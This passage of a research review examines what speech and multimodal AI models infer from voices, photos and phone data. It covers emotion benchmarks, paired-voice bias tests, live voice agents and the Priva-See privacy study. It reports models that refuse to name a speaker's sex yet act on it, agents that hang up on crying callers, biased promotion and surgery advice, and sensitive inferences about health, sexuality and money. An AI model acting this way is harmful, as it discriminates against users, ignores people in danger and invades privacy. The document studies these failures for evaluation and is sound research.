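On sarcastic recordings, no model beat the 39.0% that comes from always giving the most common answer. The models classified most of these clips as ridicule or frustration, whatever the label. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models detect the conflict but can't identify the emotion behind it. However, the models were asked about the meaning of the words when given a transcript, and about the tone of voice when given a recording. This difference may explain some of the shift towards "ridicule", since many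 sarcastic lines are recognisable in print. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) reports that conventional emotion recognisers also struggle with such conflicts.

On wordless sounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 15.7%, less than half of what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. But it had no information about which answer was most common, and it beat its own baseline by six points, so it seems to have recognised a little. The wording of the questions may also have lowered its score. One published item is a laugh that the benchmark labels as excitement, and the question asks what the "literal meaning of this statement" conveys. The model's answer, "happiness", was marked wrong, though many people would probably give the same answer if they heard only the laugh.

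### Do the models transcribe more than they listen?

Chen and colleagues conclude that audio language models "transcribe" more than they listen, but their figures suggest a milder conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat its baseline by 22 points from the recording when the words were neutral, and by 23 points from the transcript when the verbal and vocal cues matched. The two conditions use different clips, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that this model infers emotion much better from words than from voice.

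The individual answers also show some ability to hear mood. On recordings of neutral sentences, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified 40% of angry voices, 39% of sad ones and 30% of fearful ones, and it almost never labelled a neutral voice angry or fearful. When it misidentified these emotions, it usually answered "neutral", perhaps as its default when in doubt. It recognised only 8% of surprised voices and called 44% of them happy. This error is less serious than it seems, because the actors in at least one of the source collections were portraying pleasant surprise.

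The best evidence for the team's view comes from giving models the transcript as well as the recording. Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 34.0% to 19.8%. It had recognised 38% of angry voices from the recording alone, but with the transcript it recognised 11% and called 76% neutral. The transcript added no information, since the words were already in the recording. The model could evidently hear some of the anger, but it gave too much weight to the written words. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, found a similar preference for text when audio and text conflict, even after instructions to trust the audio. The wording of the questions may explain part of the drop, because many in this mode asked models to combine the words and the voice. Gemini 2.5 Pro, though, improved with the transcript, from 34.9% to 41.7%.

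*Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) points out that LISTEN's scores can't show where in the model the vocal information is lost. Chen and colleagues also don't report how well people do on the same questions, so it is unclear how far 34.9% falls below a human listener's score.

It is also hard to know how well the scores apply to everyday speech. All the recordings of neutral sentences come from actors portraying one emotion at a time on demand. An ordinary user's irritation may be fainter, or mixed with amusement. According to *Represented but Ignored* (2026), two of the source collections, CREMA-D and ESD, overlap with the training data of some audio models. This overlap could also make the scores too high.

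However, fine-tuning can help models infer much more from audio, as it did in AudioPrivacy. *SpeechSense* (2026) tested models on neutral sentences spoken with different attitudes. Further training raised the accuracy of audio models by up to 50 points. The best then reached 57%, while the best model given only the text reached 27%.

### Newer models

*Towards Fine-Grained Multi-Dimensional Speech Understanding* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on FMSU-Bench, which has over 20,000 questions in Chinese and English about 14 aspects of speech. The emotion questions have finely graded options, such as "defensive and exasperated" and "defensive yet deeply sorrowful". Some wrong options are "semantic traps", which fit the words but not the voice. The table compares the emotion scores, as percentages, with those from LISTEN where available.

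| Model | FMSU-Bench, Chinese | FMSU-Bench, English | LISTEN, neutral words, audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0 | 68.9 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.2 | 61.3 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.6 | 64.9 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 70.6 | 59.4 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 60.8 | 48.7 | 34.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores on FMSU-Bench are about twice Gemini 2.5 Pro's on LISTEN's neutral sentences, but most of that difference probably comes from the change of test. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model that scored 25.6% on LISTEN, scored only four points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro on FMSU-Bench in English. Of the three models tested on both benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Omni was the best on LISTEN and the worst on FMSU-Bench, so the two seem to measure different abilities.

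FMSU-Bench lets models use the words as well as the voice. Its sample question on emotion asks for a judgement based on "the vocal performance and textual context", and many clips come from films and television, where the script often makes the emotion clear. Li, Zhao and colleagues do not report how well models do with the transcript alone, so we don't know how much the voice contributes. The labels may also favour Google's models, because Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted them. Human experts then checked each label, and the team discarded items on which the experts disagreed, which probably removed many of the hardest clips.

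In *Beyond the Transcript*, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) measured the contribution of the sound directly, in two ways. First, they compared a model's accuracy on the original recording with its accuracy when a synthetic voice read the same words. Second, they gave the model the transcript and measured how much adding the recording helped. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19 open models on 30 tasks that depend on the recording as a whole, including emotion, sarcasm, gender, age and background sounds.

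| | Accuracy with the recording | Advantage over a synthetic reading | Advantage over the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3% | 27.7 points | 23.8 points |
| Average of 19 open models | 46.7% | 9.8 points | 8.0 points |

The claim that models mostly transcribe fits many open models but is too strong for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which clearly makes considerable use of the sound. These averages cover much more than mood, however, and some of Gemini's advantage may come from easier traits such as gender. The team also trained Qwen2.5-Omni on 219 hours of labelled audio, which raised its average on these tasks from 56.7% to 69.5%. On seven conversational emotion and sarcasm tasks with no matching questions in the training data, Qwen2.5-Omni gained about four points on average, but a second model with similar training lost about four.

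Other tests from 2026 still find that models favour the words. *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* reports that many models follow the words when the sound of a synthetic voice contradicts what it says about itself. Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* (2026) reports that live voice agents have ended calls with crying callers who insisted that nothing was wrong.

### Perceived and felt emotion

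A model's answer about emotion can be right in different senses. *Perceived emotion* is what listeners hear in a voice, and *felt emotion* is what the speaker experiences. An actor's label records a third kind, the emotion the actor was trying to convey. Most emotion benchmarks use labels from actors or listeners.

Suppose a woman has just had bad news and says "I'm fine" in a steady voice. If five listeners label the clip "neutral", a model that answers "sad" is marked wrong, even though it is right about how she feels. High accuracy on such labels shows that a model can recognize roughly the same emotions in a voice that people do. That matters for privacy, because software can then do at scale what previously required a human listener. But high accuracy doesn't show that the model can identify what a speaker actually feels, or detect a feeling she has hidden.

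Emotion labels also depend on who is listening. *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (2026) found that Chinese listeners were slightly better at identifying anger, while German listeners were better at identifying sadness. Both groups generally outperformed the speech model in the study. A majority vote among several listeners makes a label more stable, but any bias they share, such as hearing a flat voice as sad, will carry over into the label.

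Self-reports come closer to what someone feels, though people can misjudge or conceal their own state. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) used recordings with self-reports of pain, which isn't an emotion but is also private. The 51 speakers held a hand in near-freezing or warm water, read out neutral sentences and said aloud how much pain they were in. The researchers asked seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's gpt-realtime, whether each speaker was in pain.

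The models' balanced accuracy was between 48% and 50% on the neutral sentences (guessing gives 50%) and between 89% and 99.7% on the spoken ratings. A conventional classifier trained on acoustic measurements reached 65.7% on the neutral sentences, so the voices contained some evidence of pain, though not much. Gpt-realtime classified speakers as being in pain in 85% of the recordings where they reported little or none, compared with 6% when it had only the transcripts. A model could therefore wrongly judge a user to be in pain just because she spoke instead of typing.

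The models did not do much better when they could compare two recordings of one person reading the same sentence, one with pain and one without. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right recording 52.4% of the time. When the researchers replaced the audio with written measurements of each recording's pitch, loudness and other features, it was right 89.4% of the time. It could also tell which of two clips was louder or higher in pitch when the difference was large. The model apparently had information about how pain tends to change a voice but did not use it when judging the audio.

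## Decisions that change, or fail to change, with the voice

An evaluator can test whether a speaker's voice affects a model's decisions by giving the model the same words in different voices and comparing the results. This is called a *paired-voice test*. If the model recommends a loan to a young-sounding speaker but not to an old-sounding one, something in the sound made the difference, even if nobody mentioned age.

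The recordings in a pair have to differ in the trait being tested. Conventional voice conversion makes one person's recording sound like another person but keeps the original accent (*Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, 2026), so it can't produce a pair that differs in accent. Responses can also vary when the voice stays the same. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, therefore generate some sentences twice in the same voice, measure how much the responses differ, and subtract that from the difference between voices.

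### Forty-three voices and a promotion

The Princeton group that tested whether GPT-4o could name public figures also ran a small paired-voice test, reported in *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025). The team played GPT-4o the sentence "I consider myself a great construction worker" in 20 male and 23 female synthetic voices from Google and asked it to decide whether to promote the speaker to senior construction worker. They then repeated the test with a makeup sales job and tried some other decisions. The paper reports no significance tests, so the p-values in the table come from applying Fisher's exact test to its counts.

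| Decision | Male voices | Female voices | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the construction worker | 13 of 20 (65%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 0.07 |
| Promote the makeup salesperson | 9 of 20 (45%) | 6 of 23 (26%) | 0.22 |
| Suggest carpentry over housekeeping | 15 of 20 (75%) | 16 of 23 (69.6%) | 0.74 |
| Call a presentation confident | 20 of 20 | 23 of 23 | 1.00 |

The exact test asks how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this unlikely. GPT-4o promoted 21 of the 43 construction workers. If it had handed out those 21 promotions at random, the probability that exactly k would go to male voices is

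P(k) = C(20, k) × C(23, 21 − k) / C(43, 21)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding up the probabilities for 13 or more men gives 0.047. Results of six or fewer men are just as unlikely in the other direction and add 0.022, for a total of 0.069. A gap this unusual would therefore turn up by chance about once in 14 experiments, which is suggestive but short of the usual standard of one in 20.

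The test needed more voices rather than more runs, because the team set GPT-4o to give its most likely answer every time. If the true rates were 65% and 35%, an evaluator would need about 50 voices of each sex for an 80% chance of a significant result. The voices may have differed in pace or sound quality as well as sex.

GPT-4o could infer the speaker's sex from the voice. It refused every time it was asked directly whether a voice was male or female, but when the team asked it to sort rock climbers into men's and women's divisions, it was right for 90.7% of the voices. In another variant, the prompt ordered a higher minimum salary for men than for women, and GPT-4o's salary figure matched the speaker's sex for 42 of the 43 voices. That variant tests whether the model obeys a discriminatory rule, so it is weak evidence about what the model infers without being asked, but it does show that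 a model can use a trait that it refuses to state.

### Larger tests of gender, age and accent

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*, ran a much larger test with human recordings. They gave 12 audio language models clips of 91 actors speaking the same 12 neutral sentences, and asked for open-ended responses such as three hobbies the speaker might enjoy. To compare men and women, they measured how much the mix of answers differed. With two groups, their score for each attribute works out as

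100 × ½ Σ |P(v | women) − P(v | men)|

where v runs over the possible answers. A score of 14 means that 14% of the answers for one sex would have to change to match the mix for the other.

| Task | Average score of 12 models | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest hobbies | 14.0 | 20.2 | 12 |
| Write a story about an imaginary person | 12.1 | 7.2 | 12 |
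| Profile a luxury shopper | 10.6 | 14.6 | 12 |
| Judge an actor for a film role | 6.1 | 11.5 | 12 |
| Review a job candidate | 1.9 | 1.2 | 5 |

The highest score was 46, for hobby suggestions by DeSTA, a small open model. It tended to suggest cooking and yoga to women and hiking and martial arts to men. By Lin and colleagues' own measure, a score of 46 means that the answers for the two groups overlap by 54%, although they write that the answers barely overlap.

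Lin and colleagues used a more careful significance test than most. Each actor contributed many clips, so counting every clip as an independent observation would make chance differences look significant. They instead reassigned whole speakers to groups at random, 10,000 times, and checked how often the difference was as large as the real one. Their result for job candidates is a reason not to generalise from the Princeton experiment, although they did not test GPT-4o.

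Medical advice can vary with the voice too. *MedVoiceBias* (Tam and Chen, 2025) turned 170 written patient cases into speech in 36 synthetic voices and asked six models whether the patient needed surgery. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended surgery in 85.3% of cases read in young voices and 73.5% of cases read in old ones. When the models had to name the likely disease before deciding, the differences between male and female voices were no longer significant, but five of the six models still gave different answers depending on the voice's age.

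Part of the age gap may come from misheard words. A speech recogniser got 8.9% of the words wrong in the old voices and 6.1% in the young ones, and small errors seem to change this model's recommendations a great deal. The model recommended surgery for 97.6% of the original written cases but only 14.8% of the automatic transcripts. Tam and Chen's significance test also compares individual answers, although the age comparison uses only a few speakers.

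The evidence for accents is weaker. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) cloned voices with six English accents and collected 2,880 responses from three models. A language model that did not know the accent rated each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Responses to female voices averaged 3.15 for Eastern European accents and 3.62 for southern British ones. The responses were equally polite, but the less helpful ones tended to be shorter and more generic. Accent had no significant effect across all the ratings (p = 0.33), but 18 human judges who compared responses side by side ranked those to Eastern European voices significantly below those to American ones.

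The same models identified the accents correctly 19.4% of the time, barely better than the 16.7% expected from guessing. They could be acting on something they cannot report. But a single speaker voiced each combination of accent and sex, so the models may have responded to something else about that speaker's voice.

### When the answer stays the same

A model whose answer does not change may have detected the cue and set it aside, or may have missed it. To separate these possibilities, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, gave eight models 353 tasks in four versions each, with neutral or frustrated wording in a neutral or frustrated voice. The frustrated voice had no detectable effect on accuracy for seven models. But when the wording was neutral, all eight labelled that voice frustrated in at most 3.1% of clips, while human listeners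 classified the voices correctly 65.3% of the time. The unchanged accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how the models would treat frustration they had detected. The models usually did detect frustrated wording, and their accuracy did not change in that case either.

MiMo-V2.6-Flash, the eighth model, scored 7.7 points higher with the frustrated voice, though it labeled that voice frustrated in only 1.7% of clips. An evaluator who tested only whether the model could label the voice would have missed the effect.

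### Four live systems and a crying caller

Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, looked for decisions that ought to change with the voice but don't. They tested four systems that hold live spoken conversations: GPT Realtime 2 from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live from Google, and two from Alibaba, Qwen3.5 Omni Plus and Omni Flash. Each played the agent in three kinds of phone call:

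- An emergency dispatcher rings back after a dropped call. The caller says it was an accident and everything is fine, either calmly or while crying. The dispatcher should send someone to check on the crying caller.
- A bank officer checks a transfer of $8,400. The customer authorises it in a calm or frightened voice. The officer should refer the frightened customer to a colleague, since someone may be forcing her to pay.
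- A recruiter asks for help at a food drive. The person agrees sincerely or sarcastically, and the recruiter should not sign up the sarcastic one.

Each system handled each version five times. All four ended the call with the crying caller and signed up the sarcastic volunteer every time. They approved the frightened customer's transfer in 19 of 20 runs, with the one exception coming from GPT Realtime 2.

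The team then played each caller's opening words to the systems 20 times and asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. GPT Realtime 2, Gemini and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus reliably detected the emotion and said yes less often to the neutral version. Omni Plus made no mistakes. In 20 runs each, a text model given only the words never said yes for distress or fear and said yes five times for sarcasm, so the speech models' answers depended on the sound. Omni Flash did poorly, calling both the frightened and the calm customer frightened every time and the sincere volunteer sarcastic more often than the sarcastic one.

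Bartelds and colleagues conclude that three of the systems detect the emotion but don't use it when they act. However, a direct question tells a system what to listen for, while the dispatcher's instructions described the call as short and routine, so the systems might not have detected the crying unprompted. But the recruiter's standard instructions already said to listen for whether the person's agreement matched their willingness, and the systems still signed up the sarcastic volunteer.

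Further instructions had uneven effects. One version told the agent to pay close attention to how the caller sounded. A stronger version also told it not to act on the words alone if the tone suggested danger, pressure or insincerity. The table shows how many of five transfers each system escalated.

| System | Attention instruction, frightened voice | Attention instruction, calm voice | Stronger instruction, frightened voice |
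|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Plus | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 |

GPT Realtime 2 became equally cautious with both voices under the attention instruction, so it wasn't responding to the fear. Under the stronger instruction, every system still approved the calm transfer in four of five runs, which suggests that the voice now made a difference. But with the crying caller, only one run out of 40 kept the line open across both instructions and all four systems. The systems mentioned her distress more often, which is the best evidence that they could detect it during the call and still hang up. Only Gemini turned the sarcastic volunteer away, once under each instruction.

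The systems also tended to rely on the words rather than the voice when asked about accent and age. Five voices with different accents read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, with 15 runs per voice. GPT Realtime 2 named the right accent at most once per voice, and Omni Flash never did. They mostly named the country in the passage, and sometimes described Italian features that the voice did not have. Omni Plus did much better with the Indian voice (13 of 15) and the Australian and French voices (10 each), but it identified the Nigerian accent only twice and never identified the Mandarin one.

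In the age test, four mature voices read lines written for a small child to say, such as a plea for juice and animal crackers. GPT Realtime 2 never gave an adult age in 40 runs, while Omni Plus gave one twice, Omni Flash four times and Gemini 19 times. Evidently, a model could do well on accent and still do poorly on age.

With only five runs per condition, a system that kept the line open 45% of the time would still close it in all five runs in about 5% of experiments. The agreement between four systems makes such a high rate unlikely for all of them, but every run used the same synthetic opening clip, so the results could be specific to that clip. GPT-5.5 also wrote the caller's later lines during each call, so only the opening words were identical. Five human listeners heard the intended emotion in all 15 judgments of the emotional clips and in four of 15 judgments of the neutral ones.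 This shows that the crying was audible, but not that the systems would treat a real person's crying the same way.

### The same problem in 183 scenarios

A larger study supports and qualifies the main finding. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested 28 systems on 183 scenarios from 14 sectors, many based on written rules for human staff. In one, a customer agrees to have her electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeps behind her. When the audio called for a protective step, the systems carried out the routine request 41% of the time. On ordinary calls, they took protective steps only 12% of the time. The corresponding rates for a pipeline that read only transcripts were 58% and 15%, so hearing the call helped somewhat.

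To test whether a system acts on the sound, Mangla ran it on both the recording and the transcript, and compared the change with that of the transcript-only pipeline:

gain = (recording score − transcript score) for the system − (the same difference) for the pipeline

The subtraction removes changes due to transcription errors. Of the 23 systems that could take this test, 11 had a gain significantly above zero, including only one of the seven live agents.

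The four best systems acted on some emotions much more than others. When they had correctly identified panic, gasping, grief or other acute alarm, they followed the words instead of the voice 6% of the time, compared with 52% for quieter states such as confusion, resignation or tears over a debt. On emotional calls, the four systems' average gain was 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the prompt stated a rule, and zero when it didn't.

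Almost all of Mangla's recordings are synthetic, and nearly all use the same voice. An automated judge approved most of the clips, but it agreed with human listeners on only a third of the 61 clips that both rated. Some apparent failures may therefore have occurred because the cue was hard to hear.

### How one voice can tip a decision and another cannot

A voice can influence a close decision and have no visible effect on a clear one, so the Princeton result and the crying caller don't necessarily conflict. A speaker's claim to be a great construction worker gives a model almost no reason to promote or refuse them, so even a slight influence from the voice may decide the outcome. A caller who says that everything is fine, though, gives the model a strong reason to end the call.

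A rough calculation shows that the same shift in evidence can change a close decision substantially but a nearly certain one very little. Suppose a model adds up evidence as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a decision. Moving from 34.8% to 65%, as between the female and male construction workers, takes a shift of about 1.25. If the crying caller's words alone make the system 99.3% likely to hang up, an equal shift in the other direction lowers that only to 97.7%. The system would still hang up in all five runs about 89% of the time.

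Other results fit this explanation. Lin and colleagues found the largest differences in hobby suggestions, where almost any answer is acceptable, and the smallest in job reviews, perhaps because a stock sentence from an acting exercise is a bad interview answer in any voice. In *Voice or Stereotype?* (2026), the worst of five speech models misgendered 90% of speakers whose words clashed with their voice, but only 2% of those whose words matched it.

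A trait also has more influence when the prompt states it than when only the voice conveys it. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) had eight speech models choose between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations of what a speaker said. Qwen3-Omni could identify 88.1% of elderly speakers by voice, yet it chose the stereotypical continuation for them only 53.1% of the time. That rose to 85.3% when the prompt stated that the speaker was elderly.

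The explanation is still a hypothesis. The Princeton team tested a 2024 model on the speaker's sex, and Bartelds and colleagues tested 2026 systems on emotion, so the difference in results may come from the models or the traits. An evaluator could test the explanation by giving one system the same pair of voices and gradually making the words more decisive.

### Less of the voice, or more attention to it

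He and colleagues want developers to follow the *principle of least privilege*, a computer security rule that each part of a system should get only the access it needs. A PDF reader, for example, doesn't need the microphone. Likewise, an assistant that sets timers doesn't need information about the user's accent, so a cascaded system that passes on only the transcript would do. A pronunciation tutor needs the sound, but its developer could still disguise features that identify the speaker.

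The best argument for this is that a model can't misuse information it never receives. GPT-4o refused plain questions but answered reworded ones, and refusals can't prevent a bias the model never states. A rejected job applicant couldn't tell that her voice had counted against her. An employer might be liable under US discrimination law even if nobody intended to discriminate. Critics could reply that training models to behave well is simpler than redesigning them, and that photos pose similar risks. He and colleagues answer that current training is easy to get around, and that speech is unusually easy to separate into words and sound.

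But they overstate the protection when they say that differences between voices would not have occurred with a cascaded model. Speech recognisers make more mistakes with some speakers than others, so a model that reads only the transcript can still treat them differently. Shamsaie and Modarressi cite an audit in which five commercial recognisers got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

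Bartelds and colleagues draw the opposite lesson, that agents in sensitive settings should act on how people sound. Someone under threat may be unable to say so, and her voice may be the only evidence. Under existing standards for emergency calls, human dispatchers should respond to it. A cascaded dispatcher could not, and anyone who later checked the transcript would see a polite caller and a properly closed call. An unnecessary welfare check is a nuisance, while a missed one may lead to a death. Until systems can respond to how people sound, the team advises caution about using them where tone matters.

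The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because what least privilege allows depends on the task. An emergency dispatcher needs to know that a caller is crying, but rarely needs to know the caller's accent. A separate component could listen to the call and pass on the transcript with a short note, such as "the caller is sobbing". Mangla tested a version of this design. A text-only model given written descriptions of the caller's delivery took the right action on 76% of calls with an audible cue, while no audio system exceeded 57% unaided.

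Those descriptions came from the instructions used to generate the speech, so they were more accurate than an automatic listener's would be. When Mangla used a transcriber that adds its own tags for emotions and sounds, the pipeline's gain was only 0.06. What is written down also matters, since a note that the caller is elderly could introduce the stereotypes that Ambilduke and colleagues found.

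## Priva-See: what models infer from the photos and calendars on a phone

Like speech, the photos, messages and calendar entries that people give models can contain incidental signals. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) studied what models infer from phone data. Their app, Priva-See, ran on the phones of 465 volunteers and passed photos, calendars, contacts and locations to language models. Each volunteer then judged the models' guesses. Earlier research on inferring traits from writing and on locating photos from their backgrounds led up to this study.

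### Traits from writing

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how well nine models could infer eight traits from 520 Reddit profiles. The cues were often indirect. For example, someone who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the traits overall, from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. It got 86% of locations right, and still got about 55% right after software removed place names and other explicit details.

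Those scores measure agreement with the researchers' inferences, not with verified facts. The researchers did not know the Reddit users, so they read the posts, wrote down what they could infer and kept only the labels they were fairly sure of. This excluded traits that the posts gave no evidence of, so GPT-4 would probably do worse on a random trait of a random user.

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each person's own answers about their age, gender and country. They removed messages in which people described their own identity, then asked Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to guess the three traits from the remaining messages. The table converts their results into plain accuracy.

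| Trait | Always the commonest answer | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 43% | 81% |
| Gender | 66% | 76% |
| Age, in four brackets | 40% | 52% |

The model recognised 89% of the men but only 50% of the women. It often mistook women for men because it took technical questions as a sign that the user was male. It did not place any of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Place names may have helped it identify users' countries, since the filter looked for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity. It also identified many Brazilians by their use of Portuguese.

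Zaman and Garimella report that the model typically settled on the right gender within the first 5% of a user's history. But a model that labeled every user male would be right about every man from the first message and never change its answer, so the median for women, 20%, is more informative. That median covers only women whose gender the model eventually inferred correctly.

Newer models still infer more about people than the evidence supports. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about an invented person and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday present or describing the person's flat. Another model checked every claim about the person against the three facts. Depending on the model, between 35% and 49% of the claims went beyond the evidence. The rate was 35% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and 38.5% for GPT-5.5. The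 tasks did not ask for a list of traits, so many of these claims were unrequested inferences that had already shaped the answer. The rate was 27% on the most concrete task and 59% on the most imaginative, but some tasks, such as describing a stranger's flat, require some invention.

Model size does not reliably predict this ability. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that larger models generally inferred traits from text more accurately than smaller ones in the same family, but Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters was more accurate than Qwen3 with 14 billion.

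### Locations from backgrounds

Phones often store GPS coordinates in a photo's file. Deleting them leaves the street signs, buildings and plants in the picture, and *GeoCloak* (2026) points out that models can use such visible evidence instead. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test on 50 personal selfies in which OpenAI's o3 did far better than non-experts at working out where they were taken.

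Landmarks make a photo too easy to locate, so *Not Where You Think* (2026) built a benchmark of 525 ordinary outdoor photos and left out any that resembled pictures of landmarks. Models may also have been trained on published photos. To check for this, *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) tested models on 270 new photos taken in Seoul for the study. Gemini's accuracy to within a kilometre fell more than any other model's, which may mean that it had been trained on some of the older images. *Where or Who?* (2026) reports that a related problem, photographer leakage, can reverse the ranking of location systems. A system can get the place right by recognising the photographer's style or equipment, much as a classifier meant to detect depression from speech can recognise the speaker instead.

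Some smaller models beat larger ones at naming the city in the Seoul photos because they guess Seoul too often. A program that always answered "Seoul" would have scored 100% on these photos.

### Five guesses per phone

Radway and colleagues recruited American adults through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and paid them $15 each. The app collected up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, up to 5,000 contacts, the phone's current location and ten photos. It looked for revealing ones, prioritising screenshots, favourites and albums with names such as "private" or "secret".

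Llama 3.3 analysed the text and location data, and Llama 3.2 Vision analysed the photos. Both were prompted to guess about sensitive subjects such as politics, relationships, diagnoses and habits. They worked on each kind of data separately, and a final step picked the five guesses that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be accurate. The volunteer rated each guess, then read the model's reasons and rated those too.

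This produced about 2,300 guesses. One guess could cover several topics, and location was the most common, at 24.7%. The table lists some of the other topics, with examples of the evidence behind guesses that volunteers confirmed.

| Topic | Share of guesses | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Financial status | 17.4% | A calendar entry about applying for food benefits |
| Medical conditions | 8.5% | A contact at a rheumatology centre |
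| Religion | 4.5% | Calendar events run by a Unitarian group |
| Mental health | 2.6% | A calendar entry reading "Happy 2 Months on Concerta", a drug for ADHD |
| Politics | 2.4% | A contact labelled as a precinct chair |
| Sexual orientation | 1.4% | The dating app Grindr among the contacts |

Some guesses took very little inference. One came from an identity card issued by a correctional facility, and another from a screenshot showing the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet. Exact addresses appeared in 1.9% of guesses, and people's names in 2.3%.

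Volunteers rated 48.8% of the guesses accurate and another 16.7% somewhat accurate. They called 13.1% somewhat inaccurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate, and were neutral about the rest. Guesses were most often rated accurate when the model's reasons included telephone area codes (62.3%), calendar entries or reminders (59.3%), contacts (53.9%) or screenshots (52.9%). Location appeared most often, in 36.3% of the reasons, but was not among the most accurate sources. The figures by source rely on the models' stated reasons, which may differ from what led to the guesses.

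Radway and colleagues do not break accuracy down by trait, but the volunteers' explanations of errors suggest that the models were poor at inferring income. Wrong assumptions about money made up a third of the inaccuracies, although only 17.4% of the guesses were about finances. The models often assumed that someone in a wealthy area was wealthy. Another 18.7% of the inaccuracies involved timing, such as describing a past activity as a current one, and 11.9% involved facts that were true of somebody else. In one case, the model inferred from photos of a person beside a horse that the phone's owner had a personal connection to a horse, but the rider was the owner's daughter.

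An advertiser might still profit from that mistake, since the mother may be paying for the riding lessons. But the daughter never agreed to take part. About 24% of the guesses concerned "you or someone close to you", and 9.6% explicitly concerned a relative or a relationship. A calendar entry for an ultrasound appointment revealed that one volunteer's sister-in-law was pregnant. A contact in "Pediatric Medical Genetics" led the models to infer that the user, or someone close to them, had a child with a genetic condition.

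### What the volunteers' ratings can establish

The main advantage of this design is that the volunteers know the correct answers. HearSay had to take many of its labels from lecturers' biographies, which would not mention, for example, that someone has been taking Concerta for two months. The volunteers' phones also contained material accumulated over years, whereas researchers often collect or invent material for a test.

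But people can accept a guess because it is vague. Suppose that one person in 50 has a certain condition and that a volunteer feels close to 20 people. If cases are independent, the chance that the volunteer or at least one of the others has it is

1 − 0.98²¹ ≈ 35%

A model that guessed "you or someone close to you has this condition" without any data would therefore be right for about a third of users. Researchers could measure this effect by showing volunteers the guesses made about them, mixed with a few that the system had made about other volunteers, with identifying details removed. If volunteers accepted 30% of the guesses made about others and 49% of those made about them, only the 19-point difference would be evidence that the models had learned something from their phones.

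The ratings also cover only what the system mentioned. If a model correctly identified a diagnosis from one phone and missed the same diagnosis on ten others, the correct guess would count in its favour and the ten omissions would not count. Radway and colleagues contrast their 48.8% with an earlier finding that data brokers were right about people's age and gender 24.4% of the time. But the brokers had to answer the same question about everybody, while Priva-See could pick its five best guesses about each person.

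For similar reasons, it is unclear whether the team is right that the accuracy is a lower bound. A company with more data and newer models could infer more. But if it made 50 guesses per person instead of five, its guesses might well be less accurate on average.

Nearly 29% of the volunteers earned less than $25,000 a year, compared with 8.2% of Americans by the team's figures, which may have made the models' assumptions about wealth look worse. Few were over 65, and about half of those eligible declined to take part. The volunteers scored about as high on a standard privacy questionnaire as people in earlier studies, which is some reassurance that their attitudes to privacy were typical. However, the app accepted partial access to photos and contacts, so cautious volunteers could have held back the most sensitive ones.

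After seeing the guesses, volunteers were less comfortable giving a social media app each type of data, especially photos, and 52% said they would change how they grant permissions. The volunteers may have exaggerated to please the researchers, who did not check what they did afterwards.

### Comparing a guess with the base rate

The *base rate* of a trait is the share of a population that has it. In this study, 49.7% of the volunteers had at least a bachelor's degree, so an app that guessed that every volunteer had one, without opening any files, would have been right slightly more often than Priva-See.

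Priva-See's guesses were much more informative than that, because many of them concerned things that are true of very few people. The overall figure of 48.8% combines easy and difficult guesses, so it can't show how much the models learned. A better measure is *lift*:

lift = share of guesses that are right / base rate

Here is an invented example:

| Guess | Base rate | Right when the model makes the guess | Lift |
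|---|---|---|---|
| The user has a degree | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| The user takes medication for ADHD | 4% | 40% | 10 |

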